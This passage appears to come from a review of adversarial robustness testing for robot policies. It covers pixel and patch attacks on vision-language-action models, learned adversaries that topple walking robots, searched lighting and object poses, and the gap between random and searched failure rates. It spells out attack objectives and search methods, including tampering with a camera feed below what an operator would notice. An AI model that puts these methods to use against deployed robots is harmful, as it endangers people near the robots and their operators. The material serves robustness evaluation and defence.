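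Unlike the other channels, the instruction stays the same for the whole episode. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that the policy reads the instruction again at every decision. A single edit can therefore affect every action.

For camera images, the perturbation budget is usually the largest change allowed to any pixel, written $\varepsilon$. Its size depends on the pixel scale. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026), a study of world-action models, used $\varepsilon = 0.06$ on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. Kalra and colleagues used 0.0625 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about twice as large a change. Tests with patches limit the area instead. Pang and colleagues used patches that covered 5% of the image and could have any colours.

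An attack can also do more damage by altering more than one camera's image. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT on the suite of long LIBERO tasks, where it normally succeeded in 93.2% of episodes. Its success rate fell to 68.4% with a patch in the outside camera's image, 48.2% with one in the wrist camera's image, and 10.0% with patches in both.

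The adversary can fix the perturbation before the episode or recompute it during the episode. Recomputing lets the adversary adapt the perturbation to what the robot is doing, but requires it to intervene throughout. In *BadWAM*, the search took about 3 to 29 seconds per decision on one model, depending on the number of queries. That delay is workable in simulation but usually too long for a moving robot, although the code was a prototype not optimized for speed.

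The last part of an adversarial test is its goal. Most tests count any failure. *SABER* (2026), which changes only the instruction, also counts needlessly long action sequences and violations of safety constraints. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to cause one chosen action, and in one demonstration an arm stopped and held still in the middle of a task. Causing a chosen action is harder than causing any kind of failure, so a policy that resists attacks with a chosen action as their goal may still be vulnerable to attacks that aim for any failure.

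### The objective and the search

Let $o_t$ be the observation at step $t$ and $\delta_t$ the change that the adversary adds to it, so that the policy acts on $o_t + \delta_t$. For an adversary that wants any failure, the objective over an episode of $T$ steps is

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T} \Pr(\text{the episode fails} \mid \delta_1,\dots,\delta_T) \qquad \text{subject to } \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } t$$

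where $\|\delta_t\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. This is the worst-case failure defined earlier, with $S$ as the set of all perturbations within the budget. Requiring the same $\delta$ at every step makes $S$ smaller. *ANNIE* (2025) instead looks for the smallest change that causes failure, which it defines as leaving a set of safe outcomes.

The maximum is hard to find. An episode yields only one result, success or failure, after perhaps hundreds of steps, and a simulator often cannot report how a slightly different pixel would have changed that result. Many searches therefore maximize a stand-in that they can compute from a single observation. A common one is the distance $D$ between the policy's actions with and without the perturbation:

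$$\max_{\|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(\pi(o_t + \delta_t),\, \pi(o_t)\big)$$

A gradient search uses the policy's weights to calculate which small change to each pixel would raise the stand-in fastest, then moves in that direction. It can handle very many pixels at once, but it needs full access to the policy. A query-based search works without the weights by trying perturbations, comparing the outputs and moving towards whatever scored higher. Each query reveals little about an image with thousands of pixels, so this method is better suited to adjusting a few numbers, such as the settings of a lamp.

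A learned search trains a second policy to choose the disturbances. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) traces one version to 2021, when researchers proposed using reinforcement learning to learn the worst-case adversary for a policy. Such an adversary can learn to cause a small error that leads to failure later, whereas a search over single observations cannot plan ahead. However, a learned search has to run many episodes.

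*BadWAM* compared three kinds of perturbation at the same budget. One model it tested, which predicts future images and actions together, succeeded in 98.1% of LIBERO episodes without perturbation. Success fell to 71.0% under random noise, 61.5% under a query-based search and 49.2% under a gradient search. Only the gradient search needs the model's weights, and a tester without them would have missed more than half of the 21.8-point drop between random noise and the gradient search.

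### Why a large change in action may not cause failure

A perturbation can change a policy's actions a great deal without causing failure, because there are often several ways to complete a task. For example, it may make a robot reach round a bottle on the left instead of the right. The policy can also use feedback to correct errors. If a perturbation pushes the arm two centimetres off course early in a reach, the next camera image shows the new position and the policy can steer back. But the same error just before a grasp may make the gripper miss the object.

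Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measured this difference between moments. They trained an adversary that adds a small disturbance to the robot's actions and earns its reward from the outcome of the episode, so it has no incentive to change an action for its own sake. Training also produces a score $Q(s,a)$, which is higher when action $a$ in state $s$ makes failure more likely. The criticality of a state is the most that a disturbance within the budget can raise this score above its value for the demonstrator's action $a$:

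$$C_\varepsilon(s) = \max_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon_j} Q(s, a + \delta) - Q(s, a)$$

Here $j$ indexes the components of the action, such as movement along each axis. In a simulated hammering task, criticality peaked while the gripper was lining up over the handle, before it touched anything. Earlier in the reach, the policy could recover from errors of the same size. A search that maximizes the change in action does not account for when an error is most critical.

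Change in action has some value as a stand-in for task failure, but the two are only loosely related. In *BadWAM*, failed episodes had accumulated much larger changes in action than successful ones. On RoboTwin, another simulated manipulation benchmark, the same study added a penalty for altering the model's predicted images. As the penalty grew, the average change in action fell by 29%, but the success rate stayed between 84.2% and 88.3%. Each rate comes from 120 episodes, so the range amounts to about five episodes.

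The same problem affects searches for a chosen behaviour. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) notes that matching a fixed list of target actions more closely does not necessarily make the robot carry out the adversary's task. Once the robot's path changes, it may face situations that the list doesn't cover. A test should therefore count failures in complete episodes, even if its search used a substitute measure.

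### Two studies of small changes to the camera image

Kalra and colleagues tested their fixed pixel patterns on three simulated tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can to another bin and fitting a square nut over a rod. The five behaviour-cloning methods choose actions differently. Vanilla BC outputs one action for each observation. LSTM-GMM adds a memory and chooses among several likely actions. Implicit behavior cloning (IBC) scores many candidate actions and takes the best, Diffusion Policy removes noise from a random guess, and VQ-BeT picks from a learned vocabulary of movements. For each policy, the search used the policy's weights to find a pattern that raised its training loss on recorded demonstrations. The table gives success rates without and with the pattern, each from 150 episodes.

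| Algorithm | Cube (%) | Can (%) | Nut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 97 → 7 | 76 → 0 | 50 → 0 |
| LSTM-GMM | 95 → 0 | 90 → 5 | 51 → 0 |
| IBC | 76 → 69 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Diffusion Policy | 100 → 47 | 97 → 0 | 96 → 1 |
| VQ-BeT | 100 → 41 | 97 → 1 | 59 → 2 |

On the can and the nut, every algorithm that worked at all fell to 5% or less. The cube task tolerates more error, because a slightly misplaced grip still lifts the cube. IBC looks robust on the cube, but it hardly ever succeeded at the other two tasks, so its results on them can't be used to judge its robustness. The figures of 47% and 41% are also uncertain, with standard deviations of about 35 points across three random seeds.

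They then applied each pattern to policies that the search had not used. Patterns computed on Diffusion Policy transferred best. Under these patterns, success rates on the can task were 1% for vanilla BC, 11% for LSTM-GMM and 50% for VQ-BeT, compared with 72%, 83% and 93% under random noise of the same size.

On the cube task, the patterns transferred poorly between policies. The largest drop the study reports from a transferred pattern is a relative 88%, for LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 95% to 11%. Random noise alone lowered it to 41%, so nearly two thirds of the loss required no search. With patterns from a different algorithm, no other algorithm fell more than seven points below its result under random noise. Diffusion Policy kept a 97% success rate under a pattern from a separately trained Diffusion Policy, compared with 47% when the search had its exact weights.

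In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of stand-in matters. They used four reinforcement-learning agents of the Dreamer family, which keep an internal estimate of the situation and learn to predict how it will change. Ten of the 20 simulated tasks involved manipulation, and the other ten involved general control, such as balancing, walking and catching. For each task, the researchers compared random noise with five objectives for a gradient search at a range of budgets. They averaged performance over the range to get one score, where 1 would mean top performance at every budget. These are the scores of R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents overall.

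| What the perturbation maximizes | Manipulation | General control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Difference from the clean choice of actions | 0.587 | 0.351 |
| Randomness in the choice of actions | 0.468 | 0.381 |
| Pessimism about future reward | 0.497 | 0.350 |
| Shift in the internal estimate | 0.597 | 0.391 |
| Conflict between the estimate and the agent's prediction | 0.651 | 0.421 |

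All five objectives did far more damage than random noise, so a general sensitivity to poor images doesn't fully explain the agents' failures. Across the 80 combinations of four agents and 20 tasks, maximizing the difference in actions did the most damage in only 12, compared with 32 for pessimism about future reward and 28 for randomness. A tester who had used only the difference in actions would have overestimated robustness in the other 68 cases, though sometimes by very little. On general control, for example, R2-Dreamer's average score was 0.351 for the difference in actions and 0.350 for pessimism.

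The part of the agent that predicts reward and the part that chooses actions use the same internal estimate, so a perturbation that makes the predictions pessimistic probably corrupts the choice of actions too. This may be why pessimism does so much harm.

*ARB4WM* also varied which images it perturbed in four of the control tasks. When the search maximized pessimism, R2-Dreamer scored 0.442 with every image perturbed, 0.678 with only the first half of the episode perturbed and 0.737 with only the second half. Early errors do more harm because they stay in the agent's memory and affect more of the episode. R2-Dreamer scored 0.678 with every second image perturbed but 0.890 with every fourth, close to its 0.912 with random noise on every image. A few clean images in a row are apparently enough for the agent to correct its estimate.

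### What a failed search proves

If a search finds a perturbation within the budget that makes the policy fail, and the failure recurs when the tester repeats the episode, then the policy has a weakness within that budget, however good or bad the search was. If the search finds nothing, either the policy is robust or the search was weak, and the tester can't tell which from that result alone.

Pang and colleagues' results for π0.5 show how this can mislead. The policy succeeded in 96.6% of LIBERO episodes without a patch and 94.6% with a patch of random noise. Patches computed by their own methods on the vision-language model behind π0.5 lowered success only to between 92.2% and 93.9%. But a patch computed by an older method on a different VLA, with a different parent model, lowered it to 82.9%. Their own methods had missed a weakness, and even the older method had no access to π0.5's weights.

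Pang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 resists such patches partly because it refines its actions over many steps, which smooths out disturbances. This doesn't protect every policy, since Diffusion Policy also refines its actions this way, and its success rate on the can task fell from 97% to zero when the search had access to its weights.

A random baseline is one of four features that make a failed search more informative. When a search succeeds, the baseline also shows how much of the damage any disturbance would have caused. In the same study, OpenVLA succeeded in 68.8% of episodes without a patch, and the best patch computed on LIBERO images lowered this to 33.2%. A plain grey patch lowered it to 48.2%, so covering part of the image accounted for more than half of the loss. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) likewise compares OpenVLA's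 failures under attack with its failures on clean images and with a random-noise patch.

A strong test also uses several search methods. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, a version of OpenVLA trained on one kind of adversarial patch succeeded in 60.4% of episodes with that kind of patch. It succeeded in 2.8% when the patches came from a method with a different objective. A tester who used only the first method would have concluded that the training had worked.

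If the policy has a defence, the search must account for it. In the same study, the researchers protected OpenVLA-OFT by adding weight changes that other policies had acquired in adversarial training. On the long LIBERO tasks, success under the original patches rose from 10.0% to 79.4%. When the researchers computed new patches against the protected policy, success fell to 46.6%. The defence still helped, but about half of the apparent gain came from using patches designed for a different policy. *ARB4WM* found the same pattern with image compression and smoothing, which recovered less of the lost performance once the search accounted for them.

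The fourth feature is a curve of success rate against budget. With the search that also limits changes to the predicted images, the *BadWAM* model described above succeeded in 97.3% of episodes at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 63.0% at 0.06 and none at 0.20. Tested at only one budget, the policy could have looked nearly perfect or useless. A curve that levels off well above zero also suggests that the search has stalled, because no policy that depends on its cameras should succeed once the budget is large enough to erase the scene. For the same reason, failure at a very large budget provides little information about the policy.

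A test with all four features can still miss a failure, and only a mathematical proof, called a certificate, can rule out failures within a stated budget.

### Do these budgets describe a real hazard?

The usual objection to pixel budgets is that no lamp, smear or shadow changes each pixel by a separately calculated amount, so a policy that fails under such a pattern might never fail in a real kitchen. *BadWAM* accepts part of this objection. Its adversary intercepts the digital camera image before the policy receives it, and the study does not claim that a physical object could produce the same pattern.

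Security researchers reply that an intruder can make changes that would not occur naturally. Kalra and colleagues point out that developers increasingly publish trained policies with their weights and that others use them without retraining, so it is realistic to assume an intruder has full access to the policy. An intruder who controls the camera feed could also black out the image, but a person or a monitoring program would notice that and may not notice a change of 8 brightness steps in 255. The reply therefore applies only to robots whose camera feed an intruder could reach and whose operators rely on watching that feed.

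The other reply is that a search can help engineers debug a policy even if nobody would ever attack it. Ciftci and colleagues used their criticality scores to retrain π0.5 on a physical robot, giving more weight to the critical moments in the existing demonstrations. Success rose from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Each figure comes from 25 episodes, so the gain at stacking cubes is five extra successes and could be chance. In simulation, with 100 episodes per task, average success on four tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%, although success at inserting a peg did not improve. All these gains came in episodes with no adversary.

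This is good evidence for the debugging reply, but it comes from a search over small errors in the robot's actions, which any imitation policy makes. It doesn't show that fixing failures under pixel patterns would help as much. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) describes a framework that instead uses physical safety measures to guide the search, so that every reported failure corresponds to a defined hazard. That makes the outcome realistic, though the robot may never meet the perturbation that causes it.

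## What does a search find that random sampling misses?

Searching for failures takes more effort than random sampling. The fairest way to measure what the search adds is to run both on the same policy within the same limits, so any difference in the failure rate comes from how the tester chose the conditions. Researchers have compared them this way on walking robots, with limits on pushes, commands and sensor errors, and on VLAs, using ordinary objects, lamps and pictures.

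### Pushing a walking robot

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2024) tested the four-legged robot ANYmal. The tests started in simulation with a deliberately simple policy that had no cameras and relied on the robot's readings of its own body. The robot walked on flat ground at 0.4 m/s while horizontal forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis (roughly the weight of 10 kg) pushed its body.

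The researchers first ran four standard tests. One applied a constant random push, and another applied random pushes that changed every two seconds. A harsher version always used the maximum force, in random directions, and the last gave the robot a random shove lasting 0.2 seconds. None of them made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, though the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. They then trained an adversary, a second policy that observed the robot and chose a new force at every control step, and it made the robot fall every time.

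The adversary's training objective was

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\left(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r^{\text{aux}}_t\right)\right] - \lambda \prod_i \|\theta_i\|_\infty$$

The adversary loses a point for every step at which the robot has not yet failed ($\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}$). It earns small bonuses $r^{\text{aux}}_t$ for tilting the body, shaking it or overloading the motors. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. The last term penalizes large weights in the adversary's network, where $\theta_i$ stands for the weights in layer $i$. This penalty makes the forces change smoothly; without it, the adversary tended to flip between the two extremes.

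The researchers also tried an adversary with the more obvious objective of lowering the walking policy's reward, but it never made the robot fall. The policy's reward was zero after a fall and negative for very bad walking, so the adversary scored better by making the robot walk very badly without falling.

The standard tests and the adversary had the same maximum force, but the adversary could change its push at every control step, so some of the difference may come from speed rather than from the search. A contest with people suggests speed isn't the main cause. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. The volunteers could push it with up to 100 newtons along each axis and override its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds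 respectively under their attacks. An adversary with the same controls, limited to five changes per second and without access to the joint readings, needed 1.38 seconds.

Random sampling is unlikely to find a failure that depends on a sequence of well-timed pushes. Even if each push could only be fully left or fully right, 50 pushes in one second would allow $2^{50}$ sequences, or about a million billion. Most random sequences also push left about as often as right, so their effects largely cancel out. An adversary that observes the robot can push when the robot is already off balance.

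Random sampling has the same limitation when it is used for training. The researchers trained another policy under random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. It withstood stronger adversarial pushes than a policy trained without random pushes, but a new adversary still made it fall using pushes of no more than 100 newtons.

### Small errors on a policy proven in the field

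The second policy was much stronger and rarely failed in the real world. The CERBERUS team had used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground environments. It has memory and senses the height of the ground around the robot. The adversary could attack it through three channels.

| Channel | Limit |
|---|---|
| Walking commands | 0.5 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways; 0.5 rad/s turning |
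| Error in the robot's estimate of its orientation | 3° in roll, pitch and yaw |
| Force on the feet | 15 newtons |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, so an orientation error took at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to its maximum of 3°.

Within these limits, no single channel was enough to make the robot fall, but any two were. Searching each of the three channels separately would have found no failures in this policy. Sawada and Kasahara's emergent failures follow the same pattern, in which a VLA succeeds under each change alone but fails under all of them together.

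Shi and colleagues then repeated the test on the physical robot. They used only commands and orientation errors, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately. With errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance on flat ground, as it had in simulation, and a safety stop ended the test before the robot hit the floor. When they scaled the existing adversary's errors down to 2°, neither the simulated nor the physical robot fell. They did not train a new adversary for this smaller limit, however, so 2° is not necessarily safe.

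The robot's own estimator makes errors of about this size. Its error peaked at almost 3° when checked against motion capture on a flat indoor floor, and such errors tend to grow on uneven or slippery ground. The adversary's errors are therefore realistic in size, but not necessarily in timing. The adversary chose errors and commands together, based on the robot's posture at each moment, to make it fall, whereas an estimator's errors are not chosen to cause a fall. However, a slip could cause an estimation error and a hasty operator command at the same moment, so random sampling that treats the two as independent could understate the risk.

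Some failures take more than one step to cause. In simulation, an adversary that could sense the terrain first turned the robot towards the edge of a flight of stairs, then used the stairs to topple it. On flat ground, it did not turn the robot first. To find the failure on the stairs, a random test would need to produce both steps in the right order.

Controllers without neural networks can have these weaknesses too. With the same limits on commands and orientation errors, a learned adversary toppled a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot. Instead of a learned policy, the A1 used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the next movements from equations of the robot's physics.

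### What the second search could and couldn't show

To repair the field-tested policy, the researchers continued training it with the usual random disturbances, but replaced these with the adversary's attacks with a probability of 5%. They kept the share low because frequent attacks can make a policy overcautious. The retrained policy followed speed commands about as accurately as before, with the average error changing by at most 0.008 m/s over four kinds of terrain. It also coped better on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original policy quickly lost its balance.

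The researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired policy, but this adversary failed to make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The physical robot also stayed upright when an operator gave it extra pushes.

An experiment with the simple policy shows why one search's failure to find a weakness is not conclusive. The researchers deliberately trained this policy with random pushes that came mostly from the front and back. The first adversary found a weakness to pushes towards the left. After the policy was fine-tuned against those, a second adversary found the same weakness towards the right. Resistance improved on both sides only after further fine-tuning.

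Each run of the search tends to settle on one strategy. When the researchers changed the bonuses in the objective, they also found attacks that made the robot hit its own leg or overload a knee motor. The failed search on the field-tested policy is therefore good evidence that the fine-tuning repaired the known weakness, but weaker evidence that no others remain. None of the searches altered the policy's 208 measurements of ground height, and the policy may well be vulnerable to changes in them.

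### Later work on legged and humanoid robots

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest comparison on a humanoid in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*. They trained policies for the Unitree G1 to walk over difficult ground and to copy recorded human movements. The random and searched perturbations affected the same channels, including sensor readings, actions and motor strength, and had the same limits. These are the success rates in simulation.

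| Training | Random perturbations (%) | Searched perturbations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 77.3 | 0.0 |
| Random perturbations | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 97.4 | 95.7 |

Training on random perturbations raised success by 17 points in the random test but did not change it in the adversarial test. The 95.7% result is harder to interpret because that policy had trained against the same kind of adversary, and a new search might find other failures.

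This adversary also had to select when to act, because it was penalized for every step at which it intervened. In one example, it left the robot alone on flat ground, then caused a fall by intervening briefly as the robot was about to climb stairs. A random test applies most of its disturbances when the robot is stable.

The size of the gap also depends on the search method. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared methods of adding small errors to the sensor readings of two simulated four-legged robots, with the same budget for every method on a given robot. The table gives the loss of reward, where reward depends on forward speed and motor effort.

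| Method | ANYmal (%) | Aliengo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| One gradient step | 20.6 | 13.0 |
| Strongest repeated gradient search | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| Learned search that also uses gradients | 45.4 | 33.9 |

A tester using only the one-step method would have found less than half of the loss that the learned search caused. The random noise in this study had faster timing than the standard push tests at ETH Zurich, yet it had almost no effect. But the perturbations also altered joint angles, which real robots measure very accurately, so these losses are not evidence of a likely hazard.

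In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) searched for difficult terrain instead. They built each terrain from eight overlapping bumps or hollows, each defined by eight adjustable numbers. Their search keeps the hardest terrain it finds for each combination of problems, such as stumbling, hard footfalls or drifting off course. It collected 930 terrains for the two-legged robot Cassie and 1,129 for ANYmal. On one terrain, Cassie's policy consistently veered to one side while crossing a narrow platform. This happened only at a particular platform width, so hand-made test terrain might never have revealed it.

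Random settings of the same 64 numbers usually produced easy terrain, so the researchers made a harder random set by giving every bump its greatest height or depth. They compared policies given extra training on different kinds of terrain. The table shows how often ANYmal crossed without a body collision.

| Extra training | Hand-made terrain (%) | Hard random terrain (%) | Searched terrain (%) |
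|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made only | 97.1 | 86.5 | 59.8 |
| Half hard random | 97.6 | 95.4 | 87.6 |
| Half searched | 98.0 | 97.6 | 91.4 |

The search found much harder ground than random sampling did, but training on hard random terrain brought most of the improvement. Cassie's success rates on searched terrain followed the same order, at 74.3% after training on hand-made terrain, 87.6% after random terrain and 95.7% after searched terrain. The method does not guarantee that a robot can cross every terrain it generates, so some failures may not reflect flaws in the policy. ANYmal's 91.4% success rate suggests that most of its terrains were passable.

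A search can also need few trials. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) started with 10 random scenarios for a quadruped, then chose 20 more using a model fitted to the results. The failures it found occurred at high commanded speeds, when the robot came close to the boxes marking the edge of the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. Someone still has to examine the failures a search finds, because failures like these reflect the test area more than the robot's ability to walk.

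Researchers still use preset disturbances. In *ADAPT*, for instance, Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested a humanoid with pushes and uneven loads in its hands. Such tests can miss rare but serious failures. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) at the robot company ANYbotics report that these failures can persist in walking policies with high average performance. They trained a model to predict future safety problems and used it, including in two production systems, to give their policies more practice in the situations it flagged.

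### Objects, lamps and pictures on a table

*Eva-VLA* makes the same comparison for manipulation, but it changes the scene in front of the camera rather than the digital image. It separately varies the rotation of objects (three angles), a lamp (its position, spread and brightness), and the tabletop position of an ordinary picture, such as a barcode or a photograph, whose content stays fixed.

The search keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the settings. In each of 50 rounds, it draws ten settings, runs the policy with each, and then moves and reshapes the distribution to favour the settings that scored highest. A setting scores higher the more it changes the policy's actions, and it gets a large bonus if the task fails, because changed actions may not cause failure. The random baseline draws settings uniformly from the initial ranges. *Eva-VLA* reports these failure rates, averaged over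 the four LIBERO suites.

| Model | Clean (%) | Rotation: random → searched (%) | Lighting: random → searched (%) | Picture: random → searched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 56 → 83 | 38 → 63 | 33 → 71 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 42 → 68 | 26 → 48 | 21 → 56 |
| UniVLA | 7.3 | 49.5 → 88 | 12.5 → 34.5 | 14.3 → 63.8 |
| π0.5 | 4.0 | 35 → 86 | 5 → 12 | 12 → 46 |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 have almost the same clean failure rate, but OpenVLA-OFT fails five times as often as π0.5 under random lighting, so a tester can find that difference without a search. A search reveals more when the test uses the picture. Placing the picture at random raises π0.5's failure rate from 4% to 12%, which might not worry a tester, but placing it in the positions that the search chose raises the rate to 46%.

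To check whether the failures depended on particular settings, the researchers took the distributions that the search had found for π0.5 and widened them in steps. If the policy were sensitive to rotation in general, widening the range of angles would make little difference. On the suite that varies spatial relations, making the distribution ten times as wide reduced the failure rate from 98% to 18% for rotation and from 75% to 17% for the picture. Random sampling also gives 18% and 17% on that suite. The clean failure rate there is only 2%, so other rotations and positions also cause some failures, but far less reliably.

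The rotation results should be read more cautiously than the others. The search could turn objects to any orientation, to cover cases such as a knocked-over cup. That range also includes poses that many objects would rarely take, such as a bowl standing on its rim, and some in which the task might be impossible for any policy. The search's 86% failure rate and the 35% rate from random sampling both come from this range, so both describe unusually awkward scenes. The lighting and picture results are easier to relate to a real table, because the lamp stayed within limits that avoided blinding or blacking out the camera, and the picture lay flat on the tabletop.

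*Eva-VLA* also trained π0.5 on the conditions it found. The failure rate under searched conditions fell from 85.8% to 56.8% for rotation, from 12.3% to 6.3% for lighting and from 45.5% to 24.3% for the picture, so the failures were at least partly repairable. The failure rate under clean conditions rose from 4% to 5%. All three kinds of change also caused failures on a physical arm, often with jerky or oscillating movements.

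### How to read the gap

Running both kinds of test gives three failure rates: $c$ in clean conditions, $r$ under random changes and $w$ under the search. The difference $r - c$ measures how much an average change within the limits raises the failure rate, and $w - r$ measures how much more the search raises it. For π0.5 under rotation, $r - c$ is 31 points and $w - r$ is 51. Individual suites in *Eva-VLA* provide clearer cases.

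| Case | $c$ (%) | $r$ (%) | $w$ (%) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA, rotation, spatial suite | 11 | 17 | 98 | Rare, specific failures |
| OpenVLA, rotation, long suite | 46.3 | 77 | 98 | General fragility |
| π0.5, lighting, long suite | 8 | 8 | 12 | Robust within the tested set, if the search was strong |

A large gap means that the policy works in most of the allowed conditions but fails often in a few. Because the random failure rate $r$ is an average, the policy can have a failure probability of $t$ or more in at most $r/t$ of random draws. UniVLA fails in 17% of random draws on the spatial suite, so conditions in which it fails at least 90% of the time make up at most 19% of those draws. The humanoid policies trained on random perturbations failed 5.6% of the time in the random test, so the same limit for them is about 6%.

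"Rare" here means rare among the tester's random draws. A robot may meet such conditions every day if somebody always leaves the same mat under its camera. An engineer therefore has to check whether the conditions found by the search could occur where the robot works. After a repair, the engineer has to search again, as happened at ETH Zurich.

If the gap is small and both rates are high, almost any disturbance causes failures. A search then adds little, and random tests track progress with less effort. In the 2025 study *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, random noise in the speed commands was enough to cut the success rate of a walking policy that had no adversarial training to 12% at the highest noise level. The OpenVLA results of Pang and colleagues lie between the two patterns, because a patch of random noise increased failures by more than half as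 much as their best patch did.

The gap is less informative when random sampling already produces a high failure rate, because the rate can't exceed 100%. OpenVLA's gap of 21 points on the long suite is almost as large as it could be. The search may have found particularly bad rotations there, but one can't tell from the failure rates.

Developers hope for a small gap with low failure rates, and this result depends most on the quality of the search. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trained between 100 and 200 adversaries for each agent and measured the agent's robustness by the most damaging one. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) no longer counted this type of adversary as the worst case, because a newer method did more damage. The best objective can also vary between tasks, as it did in *ARB4WM*.

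With a fixed number of trials, a search also covers less of the space when it has more values to adjust. For lighting, *Eva-VLA* tried about 500 settings of only four numbers, so it is fairly unlikely to have missed a large region in which π0.5 fails. The same number of trials would cover almost none of the possible push sequences for a walking robot. The lighting search also used only a single lamp with a soft edge, so its result for π0.5 doesn't cover a room with two lamps or a flickering one.

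## Does robustness of one kind bring the other?

Fine-tuning the ETH Zurich walking robot against attacks found by search also helped it on slippery and soft surfaces that had not been chosen by a search. However, training π0.5 on the conditions that *Eva-VLA* found made it slightly worse in clean conditions.

Two hypotheses predict different results from such training. The shared-cause hypothesis is that both kinds of failure come from fragile features, which are patterns in the input that predict the right action during training but are easily disrupted. If a policy finds a bowl by its faint surface texture, both adversarial pixel changes and dim lighting can make it miss the bowl. Training the policy to use the bowl's shape instead should improve its results on both tests.

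The competition hypothesis is that making a policy resistant to a perturbation makes it worse at something else. To resist the perturbation, the policy must respond less to whatever the perturbation changes, and it may need that information for other purposes. For example, a policy that ignores all changes of colour can't pick out the red cup.

### The trade-off in image classifiers

Researchers first studied this question in image classifiers. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested that adversarial perturbations work because classifiers rely on fragile features, which fits the shared-cause hypothesis. In 2022, Mazda Moayeri, Kiarash Banihashem and Soheil Feizi instead found a trade-off, in which adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on spurious features. These features match the right answer in most training images without determining it. In Waterbirds, a set of bird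 photographs, the background usually matches the type of bird, so a classifier that relies on the background will probably misjudge a duck in a forest.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when this trade-off occurs. They analysed linear classifiers on data with a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that usually does. They trained one classifier on clean data, shifted every training example slightly in the direction that most misled that classifier, and trained a second on the shifted data. They compared the two on data in which the spurious feature matched the label only half the time.

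A simplified calculation shows why the result depends on the training data. Suppose the core feature has a strength of 1 and the spurious feature a strength of 3. If the spurious feature matches the label in 95% of training examples, its average signal is $(0.95 - 0.05) \times 3 = 2.7$. A perturbation that lowers both signals by 0.1 removes 10% of the core signal but only 4% of the spurious one, so the second classifier relies more on the spurious feature. If the spurious feature matches in only 60% of examples, its average signal is 0.6. The same perturbation removes 17% of it, so the second classifier relies more on the core feature.

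The full analysis showed the same pattern. Perturbations made the classifier less robust to the shift when the spurious feature was strongly correlated with the label and easier to detect than the core feature. They could make it more robust when the correlation was moderate, or when the core feature was easier to detect. It gained robustness only when the budget limited the change to each feature separately, as pixel budgets do. Limiting the total size of the change produced no consistent gain.

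Robot demonstrations may often resemble the harmful case. In LIBERO, the target object's usual position is an easy and nearly perfect predictor of the right movement, which may be why OpenVLA and π0 kept reaching for that position after the object had moved. But the analysis covers only linear classifiers and synthetic data, so it is at most a hint about how a VLA would respond to adversarial training.

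### Adversarial training on robots before VLAs

Adversarial training chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to minimize its loss under the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i + \delta)\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct output for input $x_i$. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tried this on a wheeled robot that follows a person at about a metre. One network recognized the gestures that switched the robot on and off, and they trained it with pixel budgets of 0, 1 and 2 brightness steps out of 255.

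A second network turned laser distance readings into movement commands. For this network, the researchers replaced the pixel budget with a rule against driving forward when something was within 20 cm of the robot's front, and their training method guaranteed that the network obeyed it. The rule applied at level 1 when three neighbouring beams detected the obstacle, and at level 2 when at least one did. Level 3 also covered more open surroundings. The researchers tested every network in seven scenarios on the physical robot.

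| Network and training | Validation accuracy (%) | Result in seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|
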